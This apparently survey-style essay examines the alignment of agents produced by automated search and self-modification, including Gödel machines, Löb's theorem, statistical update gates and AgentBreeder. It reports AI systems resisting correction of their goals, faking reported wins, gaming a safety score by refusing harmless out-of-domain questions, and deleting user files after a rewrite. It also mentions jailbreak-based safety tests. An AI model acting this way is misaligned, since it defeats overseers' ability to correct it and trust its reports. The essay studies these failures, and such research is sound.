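*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) introduces InterpAgent, which automates more of the investigation. It proposes an explanation of a feature, tests and revises it, and records the evidence. It can also intervene on a feature to check whether the feature has the effect the explanation implies. The paper leaves intervening on several features at once and tracing circuits for later work.

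*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that studies each component of a circuit in turn, designing and running its own experiments. Its explanations looked competitive with those of human researchers, but this agreement hid deeper problems with the evaluation. For example, a language model that read the published explanation during training might reproduce it without discovering anything. An architecture that a search has just invented would have no published explanation for the agent to copy, or for researchers to check the agent against. As a first step, the paper offers a measure that doesn't rely on human explanations. But the circuits it studies are made of attention heads and feed-forward layers, which are the known parts of a transformer.

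Automated interpretability can now speed up research on architectures that people already know, but it still falls well short of what Ecoffet and colleagues asked for. Their reply is much weaker, though, for the many recent searches that only rewrite the scaffold around an existing transformer. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams identified it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Those tools should work just as well on the model inside a generated agent if the search hasn't changed that model.

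### Starting from models trained on human text

Bostrom's argument about evolution concerned a search that begins with nothing human in it. Today's generating processes usually begin with a foundation model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. In 2019, Clune suggested giving the environment generator internet access so that it could set tasks from textbooks or from videos of people doing things. He thought the resulting AI might communicate with people and understand them better. Sheth and colleagues say that researchers long struggled to guide open-ended search towards things people find meaningful, and that recent work uses language models for this because they have an implicit understanding of human preferences.

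Many processes also leave the foundation model's weights frozen. In Meta Agent Search, each generated agent was new code around an unchanged GPT-3.5, so whatever the model had learned about following instructions or refusing harmful requests was available to every agent that called it. If the search only rearranges calls to a language model, then aligning the agent is mostly the ordinary problem of aligning the language model. A developer worried about the agents could improve their behavior a lot by choosing a better-behaved model.

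This argument has limits, because the agent's behaviour depends on the code as well as the model, and changes to the scaffold alone can weaken safe behaviour. Bostrom's reply to Davis, that a model can understand human preferences very well without acting on them, also still applies. Even so, an agent built on a language model starts with something that people have already tried to align, unlike the walkers in POET, which a blind search assembled from random weights and which had no human values to lose.

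### A language model as the judge of what is interesting

Foundation models can also supply human judgement by deciding what the search should explore. In 2019, Clune could not say what an environment generator should be rewarded for. Zhang, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2023) proposed an answer in *OMNI*. They start from the fact that a learner in a rich environment can always find more tasks that are new and learnable but pointless. A household robot, for example, could rearrange the silverware forever. Earlier researchers had tried to define interestingness with a formula, but agents tended to satisfy the formula in trivial ways, such as by producing endless solutions that differed only on the surface. Zhang and colleagues instead ask a language model which tasks are interesting, on the grounds that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring.

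OMNI combines this judgement with a measure of *learning progress*, which is how much the agent's success rate on a task has recently changed. Tasks that the agent always fails or always completes show no progress, so the algorithm rarely selects them. The language model then labels the remaining tasks as interesting or boring, based on what the agent can already do. The algorithm multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001, so the agent almost never trains on it.

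Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They counted 15 of Crafter's own tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. They then added 90 boring tasks, repetitions such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent was bound to fail. GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting. In a second setting, BabyAI, the agent follows instructions on a small grid, and GPT-4 judged 1,364 possible tasks. The third setting was a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks the agent learned over ten runs.

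| How the algorithm chose tasks | Crafter, interesting and boring (105) | Crafter, interesting only (15) | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and a language model | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

The agents that trained mainly on interesting tasks also learned more of the boring ones. In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model did nearly as well as an oracle built for comparison. The kitchen result is harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues could test agents only on tasks that had come up during training. The researchers told GPT-4 to propose learnable tasks, while the other two methods drew theirs from random combinations that were often too difficult.

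*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the idea to environments written as code, which can in principle include the doors and chess games that POET could not represent. It also adds a second check. After a model writes a new task, the system retrieves the most similar tasks from the archive, and a model decides whether the new one is interesting compared with them. The designers added this step because the whole archive would not fit in a prompt, and because models can often judge a solution more easily than they can produce a good one.

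What these models judge and what the agent learns from them both matter for alignment. In OMNI, a separate network learned by trial and error and received a reward for completing whichever task came up. The language model's knowledge of people affected which skills the agent practised, but it didn't give the agent a goal of pleasing people or avoiding harm. A task can also be interesting without being good. A model that judges interestingness could reasonably approve a new way to pick locks, for example.

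### Why the judge is still a proxy

Even where people want interestingness, the model's rating of it is a proxy that a search can exploit. Zhang and colleagues expect any such model to show faults once something optimises against it, for example if a task generator is trained to produce whatever the model rates as interesting.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are worth learning. The judge accepts 90 of those and 18 of the 900 dull ones, so it is right about 972 of the 1,000, and most of what it accepts is good. Suppose also that the 18 dull tasks all have long, impressive descriptions, and that the judge accepts nearly every task with such a description. A generator trained to get its tasks accepted then does better by writing long, impressive descriptions of dull tasks than by looking for worthwhile ones, a tenth of which the judge rejects. No one could predict this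 from the judge's accuracy on the first 1,000 tasks.

OMNI's results don't show how serious the problem is, because the experiments put little pressure on the judge. Crafter and BabyAI had fixed lists of tasks, and nobody trained GPT-4 to propose kitchen tasks that the judge would approve. OMNI-EPIC puts somewhat more pressure on its judge, because tasks that pass the judge's check go into the archive and help inspire later ones. A mistake by the judge could therefore affect later tasks, even though no generator is being trained.

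As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest continuing to collect human ratings and using them to correct the judge. They model this on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for making language models helpful, in which people's ratings train a reward model that then scores the language model's answers. The reward model is also a proxy, and it can fail in the same way when a system optimises against it. So the objection shows that foundation models do not remove the problem of value specification, but not that generated agents have a special version of it. If anything, it supports the sceptic's case, since the fault and its remedy are both familiar from ordinary alignment.

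### How far machine designs stray from human ones

When asked to design AI methods, current language-model agents mostly produce something that people have already published. This gives some reason to doubt Clune's prediction that AI-generating algorithms will produce a much wider variety of intelligent beings than human designers, who are limited by their imagination, could build by hand. He thought different runs might even produce different alien cultures. If he is right, experience with human-designed systems will be a poor guide to generated ones.

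The evidence comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*. They chose six tasks: identifying bird species in photographs, classifying emotions in text, two problems about networks of linked items and two about forecasting. For these they collected 327 published human entries. With the help of language models and human experts, they broke the methods for each task down into modules and listed the choices that people had made for each module. A method then becomes a list of choices, and the distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. For a machine-designed method a, what matters is the distance to the nearest method h in the human collection H:

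d(a, H) = min over h in H of Σᵥ 1[xᵥ(a) ≠ xᵥ(h)],

where xᵥ is the choice made for module v, and the bracket counts as 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. For example, an image classifier might use a familiar network and a familiar way of combining predictions, but a loss function that nobody in the collection had paired with them. Its distance would be 1. The measure ignores differences in numerical settings and minor details of the code.

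Yang and colleagues gave six agents each task twice, once with the human papers and code and once without. Each of the 72 configurations had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit up to ten solutions. Of the solutions, 45.3% had the same list of choices as a human method, and another 28.4% differed in one module. Only 3.2% didn't fit the human-derived modules at all. For five of the six agents, between 68.1% and 98.8% of solutions matched a human method or differed from one in a single module. The agents also tended to repeat designs. On average, the five most common designs for a task made up 59.7% of its solutions.

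The agents rarely consulted existing work. Five of them had internet access but searched for existing methods in only 2 of their 60 configurations, and when the human papers were provided, the agents opened 5.4% of them. Yang and colleagues infer that the agents relied mainly on what the underlying models had learned in training, which fits the sceptic's view that generated systems are products of human knowledge. Solutions close to human designs also tended to score better. Agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 configurations, eight of them on the emotion task, and none of the 23 solutions outside the human-derived modules ranked in the top quarter for its task. A search that keeps whatever scores best would therefore have been unlikely to keep the strangest designs.

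The sixth agent, MLEvolve, doesn't fit the sceptic's case as well. It is a self-evolving system built to discover machine-learning algorithms, which makes it more like a generating process than the general coding agents in the study. Only 16.4% of its solutions were within distance 1 of a human method, and 57.2% differed in three or more modules. The underlying model can't explain the difference, because MLEvolve ran on GPT-5.5, as did OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which was among the five that stayed close to human methods. MLEvolve also had no internet access, but the other agents used theirs so rarely that this is unlikely to explain the difference either. It is more likely that its search procedure led the same model further from familiar designs, though a single system is weak evidence, and MLEvolve came last in the overall ranking.

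Stronger models might depart further from human designs, or they might just get better at recombining them. A search that ran for weeks and rewarded novelty would have more opportunity to depart from human designs than an agent given ten submissions and scored only on performance. The study can't show how such systems would behave.

It also gives no direct evidence about values. The agents were designing classifiers and forecasting methods, which have no goals of their own, and two systems with identical designs can pursue different goals. The agent that looked for exits and the agent that looked for green things could have had the same architecture and training algorithm, in which case the distance between them on Yang and colleagues' measure would be zero. A familiar design does improve the chance of finding out which of the two agents one has, because interpretability tools made for human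 designs should still work on it.

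## Allowing only changes that are proved safe

Interpretability tools help people examine an agent after a search has produced it. Under a stricter proposal, an agent may rewrite itself, or hand over to a successor, only after it has proved that doing so is good by its present goals. If every agent in a line of successors follows this rule, the first agent's goals should last through the whole line. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses the word *tiling* for an agent that keeps creating similar or better versions of itself in this way, like a repeating pattern.

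The rule matters most for agents that modify themselves, as in *Hyperagents*, because a mistake in one round can affect how the agent makes every later change.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The best-known version of the rule is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Schmidhuber introduced in *Gödel Machines* (2003). In a survey co-written with Schmidhuber, Ren and colleagues describe it as the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement. The machine starts with two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs that some rewrite of the machine's code would be an improvement.

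An improvement is anything that raises the machine's *utility function*. In the typical case this is

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where s is the full contents of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each time step, T is the end of the machine's life, and μ is a probability distribution over how the environment will react. In words, the utility of a situation is the total reward the machine can expect from then on.

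The machine's proofs about its utility start from *axioms*, statements accepted without proof. Some describe the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory. Others define rewards and costs, such as a rule that total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of memory are both 1. Others cover arithmetic and probability, the utility function, what the designers know about the environment, and the initial contents of the memory, which include the machine's own program. Schmidhuber says the last group is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

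The *proof searcher* then tries many short programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, a valid consequence of earlier lines, or a fact the machine has just read from its own memory, so they can't insert an incorrect step. The searcher gives more time to programs that looked more promising at the start. In phase i, a program with initial probability P gets up to 2ⁱ × P steps. For example, a program with probability 1/8 gets at most one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10.

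Each of these programs can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's code. The machine switches to the replacement only after it has proved a *target theorem* of the form

u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t).

The replacement may then rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the theorem, the value of not switching, includes whatever the machine would find later, because a machine that doesn't switch keeps searching. Suppose a rewrite available now would bring a total reward of 110, while waiting would lead to a different rewrite and a total of 130. The target theorem for the first rewrite is then false, and a machine with true axioms won't prove it. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and its original proof searcher, provided the axioms are consistent. He accepts that the machine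 must ignore any improvement it can't prove.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

A Gödel machine may rewrite its own utility function, but the target theorem evaluates the rewrite using the machine's current utility function. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions pursue it too. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised this argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

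Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and values winning. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum value to every situation. Suppose ten games remain, each win is worth 1, and the agent will win 60% of the games if it keeps its goal but 5% if it stops caring about chess.

| Kind of agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
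|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how its play will change | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal, the ignorant agent is indifferent and might replace it by accident, and only the realistic agent has a reason to keep it. More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its own utility function, every policy it changes to will also act optimally by that original function. The Gödel machine is realistic in this sense, since it uses its current utility function to judge what the new code would do.

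The proof assumes that the agent knows the consequences of every change it could make to itself. This assumption is hard to satisfy, and it becomes harder as successors become more capable than the agents that make them.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

If an agent could predict everything its successor would do, it could check each action for safety in advance, but it would have little reason to build the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore proposed in 2013 that an account of how one agent can trust another must allow for the first being unable to predict the second's decisions. The trust then has to rest on more abstract facts about how the second agent reasons. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this the Vingean Principle.

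The obvious way for an agent to prove its successor safe is to use the fact that the successor follows the same rule it does. Suppose that agent A and its successor B both reason in a formal system T, which contains ordinary arithmetic and some axioms about the world. B takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. A tries to prove, also in T, that every action B takes will be safe.

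1. A can prove that B will take action b only if T contains a proof of "b is safe".
2. To conclude that b is safe, A also needs to prove "if T contains a proof that b is safe, then b is safe".
3. Löb's theorem applies to statements of exactly this form. For any statement X, if T proves "if T contains a proof of X, then X is true", then T also proves X.
4. So A can trust B about b only if T already proves that b is safe.

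A wanted to trust B about every action, including actions that A hasn't examined, some of which will be unsafe. If A could prove the statement in step 2 for an unsafe action, then T would also prove that the action is safe. So a system that never proves falsehoods can't give A the general trust that A needs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the same point: a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already settle that statement.

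The theorem sounds implausible, but its proof is fairly short. In it, □X means "T contains a proof of X", and we assume that T proves □X → X. Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences gives a sentence L equivalent to □L → X, which means "if T contains a proof of L, then X is true".

1. Suppose T contains a proof of L. Then it also contains a proof of □L → X, which is what L means.
2. It contains a proof of □L as well, because T can verify its own proofs. Putting the two together gives a proof of X.
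3. T can itself carry out the reasoning in steps 1 and 2, so T proves □L → □X. We assumed that T proves □X → X, so T proves □L → X.
4. But □L → X is equivalent to L. So T has now proved L, and can verify that it has, which gives □L. From □L and □L → X, it follows that X.

If X is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. The Gödel machine's optimality depends on the consistency of its axioms, so the machine can't prove that it is optimal. The obstacle may also affect fairly simple rewrites, such as making part of the proof searcher twice as fast, though Schmidhuber suggests that the benefit of this rewrite could be easy to prove. One benefit of a faster searcher is that it finds good rewrites sooner. To count that benefit, the machine would have to show that the rewrites it can prove to be good really are good.

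### Ways round the obstacle and their costs

The simplest way around this problem is to let A reason in a stronger system than B. If A has an extra axiom stating that T is reliable, it can trust a successor that uses T. But B doesn't have that axiom, so it can only trust a successor that uses something weaker than T. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that T plus the earlier axioms is reliable, can approve ten generations before the axioms run out. Each generation can also prove less than the last, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is meant to achieve.

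Another option is to let the successor think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests this to make the question of trusting the successor more manageable. For example, the successor B could send the old agent A a proof that some action is safe, and A could check the proof line by line before acting. A then never needs to assume that B's proofs are sound in general. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. The drawback is that A remains in charge of every action and can approve only what it has the time and ability to check.

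Researchers can also weaken the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem uses three rules: an agent that knows "if P then Q" and knows P also knows Q, an agent that knows something knows that it knows it, and an agent knows whatever its logic proves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include these rules and self-referential sentences, and offers two logics that avoid the problem. A logic that keeps self-referential sentences but avoids Löb's theorem has to weaken at least one of the three rules, though we would normally want a careful reasoner to follow all of them.

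A more popular approach is to give up certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, which leaves open what happens afterwards. Demski and colleagues build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They consider agents that maximise expected utility according to their initial beliefs, and prove that, under certain conditions, such agents have no reason to modify themselves.

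The simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its entire policy (its response to every situation it might face) at once. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that leads to the same outward behaviour without it. If the agent's success depends only on its behaviour, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. However, the agent has to work out all its future decisions in advance, which the Vingean Principle was meant to rule out.

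An agent that decides one situation at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it pressed red the first time, pressing red again is worth $4 on average and pressing green is worth $2. So it presses red, even though it would have earned more by modifying itself beforehand to press green both times. Demski and colleagues can rule out such cases by assuming that the agent has no such coordination problems. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent then trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its decisions are good. They also try narrower assumptions, and present all of these results as preliminary sketches.

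### What a proof would protect

Even without Löb's theorem, a proof would protect only the goal that someone had written down. Suppose the robot vacuum is a Gödel machine whose utility is the amount of dirt it collects. It could find a valid proof that it should puncture its own bag, and rewrite itself to do so. If the company then tried to make it value clean floors instead, the machine would collect less dirt, so its current goal would give it a reason to resist the correction.

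Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation" if the original utility function is bad. Their realistic agents resist attempts to correct a badly specified function. Their theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. The agent would keep its utility function and change only the information the function receives. A Gödel machine whose reward depends on two bits of memory could do the same if it found a way to make the outside world set those bits.

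Most generated agents don't have a written goal. In the maze example, the green-seeker learned its objective during the search rather than having it written as an axiom. If it could reason about its own modifications, it would have the same incentive to preserve its objective as the exit-seeker would. The designers could instead require a proof that each change raises the score that drives the search. But that proof would be about the explicit incentive, which doesn't distinguish the two agents because they scored the same.

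Proving anything useful about a real AI system is also very hard. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial, so they test each change on coding benchmarks instead. Proof is difficult partly because the effect of a change to a scaffold depends on the language model it is used with. A new tool might improve one model's performance and worsen another's, and no practical set of axioms describes how a particular model will respond.

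The main obstacle here is probably the lack of a true and sufficiently detailed set of axioms about large neural networks, and about the people and organisations that an agent deals with, rather than the limits that Gödel found. Programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs, even though no method can do so for all programs. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that formal reasoning can handle uncertainty, but that the model and the proof are hard to obtain for a complex learning system. Schmidhuber replies to worries about unprovable improvements that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. But people adopt a great many improvements because they have tested them, without proof.

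### Statistical tests with an error budget

Wu and colleagues propose keeping the Gödel machine's strict control over changes but replacing the proof with a statistical test. The test compares a candidate with the current system on fresh examples. The user chooses a limit, δ, on the probability that the system will *ever* adopt a change that isn't an improvement.

Running every test at the usual 5% error rate wouldn't achieve this. If a generating process proposed 100 useless changes and the tests were independent, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time. So Wu and colleagues treat δ as a budget to spend across all the tests, including the ones that candidates fail. One way to divide it is to give test number k an error rate of

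α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

With δ at 5%, the first test gets a rate of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many tests the system runs.

One of the tests works like a series of bets on the candidate. It starts with a stake of 1 and, after each example, multiplies the stake by 1 + λX, where X is the candidate's score minus the current system's score, between −1 and 1, and λ is the fraction of the stake at risk. The system adopts the candidate if the stake reaches 1/α. If the candidate is no better than the current system, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With λ at 0.5, a candidate with X = 1 on every example would need 10 examples to pass the first test and 19 to pass the tenth.

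If the assumptions behind the tests hold, the probability of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ. If the measure of utility also stays the same throughout, the system never gets worse by that measure, with probability at least 1 − δ. A system that rejected every change would also satisfy this guarantee, because it covers only wrongly adopted changes.

The system may not rewrite the evaluator, the test data or the record of the remaining budget. This restriction avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem, because the system never has to certify its own standard of evidence. But it also means that the system can't improve the evaluator, which determines what counts as an improvement, so people have to get it right.

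In a revised version of the paper, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small problem, choosing settings for a numerical integration program. When the system adopted any change that looked good on eight examples, it made at least one bad change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the error budget, it made none. Its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% without the budget, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. Giving every change its own 5% test, with no overall budget, also produced no errors and took fewer comparisons. The experiment supports careful testing but doesn't show that the lifetime budget is worth the extra comparisons.

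In another experiment, the system considered two changes to an image classifier. It adopted the first, which raised accuracy on held-out images from about 65% to 77%. The second had seemed 0.4 percentage points more accurate during development. But in 25,000 fresh comparisons, only the new version was right 401 times and only the old version was right 405 times, so the system kept the old version.

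Small improvements are expensive to confirm. For a simpler test that uses a fixed number of examples, Wu and colleagues show that a candidate with a true advantage of μ will pass with probability at least 1 − β if the number of examples exceeds

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

For an advantage of one percentage point and a 90% chance of passing, this gives about 236,000 examples for the first test and 368,000 for the tenth. Fewer might be enough, and other tests can be more efficient, but the number needed rises steeply as the improvements get smaller and the remaining budget shrinks.

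A rewrite can also fix some failures and introduce others. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, address this for agents that rewrite their scaffold around a fixed language model. They require a candidate to do sufficiently better on tasks where the current agent fails, and to change little on tasks where it succeeds. If Z is the share of attempts that fail, L is the contribution of improvements on those tasks to the overall average score, and d is the largest average change allowed on the rest, then the overall gain is at least

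L − (1 − Z)d.

Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time and a rewrite raises its average score on those tasks by 0.2. Then L is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If d is 0.05, the rewrite could lose at most 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 on the other tasks, for a net gain of at least 0.025. Measurement error reduces the gain the test can guarantee. If each adopted change passes such a test and the total error stays within a budget, the guaranteed gains add up over the whole run.

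This method eventually can't approve any more changes, because a good agent has few failures left to fix. For an agent that fails 4% of the time, with d still at 0.05, this happens once the average score reaches 0.952, even with perfect measurements. Cai and colleagues offer another rule, based on each candidate's measured losses, that can approve changes beyond this limit, but confirming ever smaller gains can still require more and more evaluation.

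All these guarantees need suitable test data, which is hard to ensure when an agent influences its own tasks and evaluations. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) builds a system with similar statistical gates and an error budget, and conjectures but does not prove that the guarantees hold in this setting. One model solved 28 of 52 software-repair problems with the system and 24 without it, and another solved 34 with it and 29 without it. But these were single runs, and Sengupta left out the gate for changes to the scaffold because it took too long. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether that gate would keep a self-modifying agent safe.

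Finally, the tests of Wu and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues certify an average score, so a rewrite can pass even if it causes rare disasters. Suppose a rewrite raises an agent's success rate by two percentage points but makes it delete a user's files once in every 10,000 tasks. Even if each deletion turns a success into a complete failure, the deletions lower the average by only 0.01 percentage points, so the rewrite counts as an improvement. The designers could penalize deletions much more heavily, but the tests require scores between 0 and 1, so they would have to score ordinary successes and failures closer together. If a success scored 1, an ordinary failure 0.99 and a deletion 0, the two-point improvement would shrink by a factor of 100, and by the formula above, confirming it could take 10,000 times as many examples.

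## Building human values into the search

The tests that Wu and colleagues proposed control how easily a system adopts a change, but someone still has to choose how to measure improvement. If that measure covers only performance, safety has no effect on which agents survive. Some researchers therefore want to build human values into the process that generates agents, through its rewards and limits on what it may try. They accept that nobody can specify the agents in advance, but think people can still steer the search towards good ones.

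Ecoffet and colleagues are unsure whether this can work, because nobody yet knows how predictable open-ended searches are. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) is more hopeful. It describes how people and AI systems could build on each other's discoveries, with an opportunity to add safety methods at every exchange.

### AgentBreeder: selecting for safety as well as capability

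Meta Agent Search selected agents only for performance. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) added a safety score. It evolves multi-agent scaffolds, which are programs that give several copies of a language model different roles and have them debate or check each other's answers. It starts with the same seven published designs that Hu and colleagues used, then repeats four steps.

1. It scores each new scaffold twice, once on a capability benchmark and once on 100 harmful requests that use known tricks to get past a model's safety training. A language model judges the responses by yes/no questions, which Rosser and Foerster derived from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models.
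2. It groups similar scaffolds. An embedding model turns each scaffold's name and code into a list of 12 numbers, and scaffolds with similar numbers go into the same group. This stops one successful family from taking over the whole search.
3. It picks parents from each group's *Pareto front*. A scaffold is on the front if no other scaffold in the group is at least as good on both scores and better on one.
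4. It breeds ten new scaffolds. A designer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, either combines two parents or, twice as often, changes one of them according to a short written instruction. One such instruction is to add an agent that oversees the ethics of each decision.

Suppose a group contains three scaffolds. The first scores 80 on capability and 30 on safety, the second scores 70 and 60, and the third scores 65 and 50. The third can't become a parent because it scores lower than the second on both measures. The first two both can, because choosing between them would require deciding how much capability to give up for safety, and the search doesn't make that decision.

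Rosser and Foerster ran the process for 20 generations on each of three capability benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). GPT-4o mini ran the scaffolds, and the three runs cost about $600 in total. From each run they chose the scaffold with the highest sum of capability and safety scores, excluding any that had gamed the safety score. The table gives results on held-out questions, all out of 100, with margins of error of roughly 4 to 7 points.

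| Run | Capability, best starting design | Capability, chosen scaffold | Safety, best starting design | Safety, chosen scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 40.8 | 86.0 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 40.8 | 84.4 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 40.8 | 49.2 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety improvement of 79.4% over the safest starting design, or about 32 points. The percentage is the average of three relative gains of 111%, 107% and 21%. The gains on DROP and MMLU are large, but the gain on GPQA is close to the margin of error.

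They also say that capability stayed the same or improved, but this isn't true of DROP, where the chosen scaffold scored below six of the seven starting designs and 16 points below the best. Another scaffold from the same run scored 79.0 for capability but only 46.4 for safety, so a developer would have to give up 17 points of capability to gain about 40 points of safety. The 21% improvement they report on GPQA comes from a scaffold they didn't choose, which did badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions they used to check that the scaffolds still gave useful answers.

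This check mattered because the scaffold with the highest safety score, 95.2, scored only 49.6 on TruthfulQA, where every starting design scored at least 85. Rosser and Foerster found that scaffolds could game the safety score, for example by refusing any question outside their own domain. The check was not part of the search, so nothing discouraged the search from producing such scaffolds. One of the written instructions may even have encouraged them, because it suggested returning a default output whenever the scaffold detects something harmful.

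A second round of tests makes the GPQA result look even weaker. One of the starting designs scored 55.6 for safety this time, well above the baseline of 40.8. Rosser and Foerster also tested the best agents from Hu and colleagues' search, which had ignored safety, and these scored between 57.0 and 76.4 for safety. The agent designed for GPQA scored 61.0 for safety and 37.4 for capability, beating AgentBreeder's chosen scaffold on both. Rosser and Foerster conclude that a search that ignores safety doesn't push agents strongly toward or away from it, which fits the wide spread of these scores.

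AgentBreeder also has an adversarial setting, which searches for scaffolds that make the underlying model less safe, so that developers can find weaknesses before release.

### Combining the two scores

A simpler process would average each scaffold's capability and safety scores and keep the scaffolds with the highest averages. But this can overlook balanced designs. Suppose scaffold A scores 90 for capability and 10 for safety, B scores 45 for both, and C scores 10 and 90. With equal weights, A and C average 50 and B averages 45. With any other weights, B still averages 45, and either A or C averages more than 50.

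Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, judge a candidate by its largest shortfall instead. They evolve scaffolds for coding agents and score two things: whether the code passes its tests, and whether it withstands a known attack. The process keeps several scaffolds at once, each the best found so far for a different pair of weights. For weights λ, a candidate's shortfall is

g = max over j of λⱼ(zⱼ − fⱼ),

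where fⱼ is its score on objective j and zⱼ is the best score that any candidate has reached on that objective. In the example above, z is 90 for both objectives. With weights of one half, B has a shortfall of 22.5 and the other two have 40, so B wins.

The next table compares several rules on 30 programming tasks, the same tasks on which the scaffolds evolved. The numbers are percentages.

| What the search rewarded | Passed tests | Secure | Both |
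|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Passing tests only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Fixed security threshold | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Full Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

Searching for both properties clearly worked better than searching for one. The evidence for the shortfall rule is weaker. When Yu and colleagues used it without the other parts of their system, only 63.3% of the code was both working and secure, less than with the weighted sum. They attribute their advantage to the whole system, which also separates general components from benchmark-specific ones and plans a workflow for each task.

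Much of the security gained in such a search may not carry over to other tasks. On tasks with unfamiliar kinds of vulnerability, the full system kept 20.0 of the 36.6 points it had gained. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that rewarded both objectives through a single score lost all 20.0 points it had gained. Scaffolds that evolved only to pass tests were 3.4 points less secure than the original, but that is a difference of about one task out of 30.

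The fixed security threshold did poorly because it doesn't reward security improvements once a scaffold has met it. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) avoids this problem by setting a threshold on usefulness instead and minimising security risk among the agents that meet it, so an agent that refuses every task can't be selected. *MOAE* (2026) rejects candidates that do worse than the starting agent on either the task or safety.

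Researchers can also apply this approach to a model's weights. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes EvoPref, which evolves a population of small add-ons to a language model's weights and scores each one for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. These three criteria cover more of what people value than resistance to harmful requests does, but someone still has to turn each value into a score.

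### What a safety score measures

A safety benchmark is an explicit incentive, and its scores can be sensitive to details that have little to do with safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three common scaffolds, in 60,112 scored evaluations. In a further experiment, switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, models scored 19.6 points higher when the questions were open-ended. Because the two forms also used different scoring methods, Gringras attributes these gaps to measurement and not to any change in the models.

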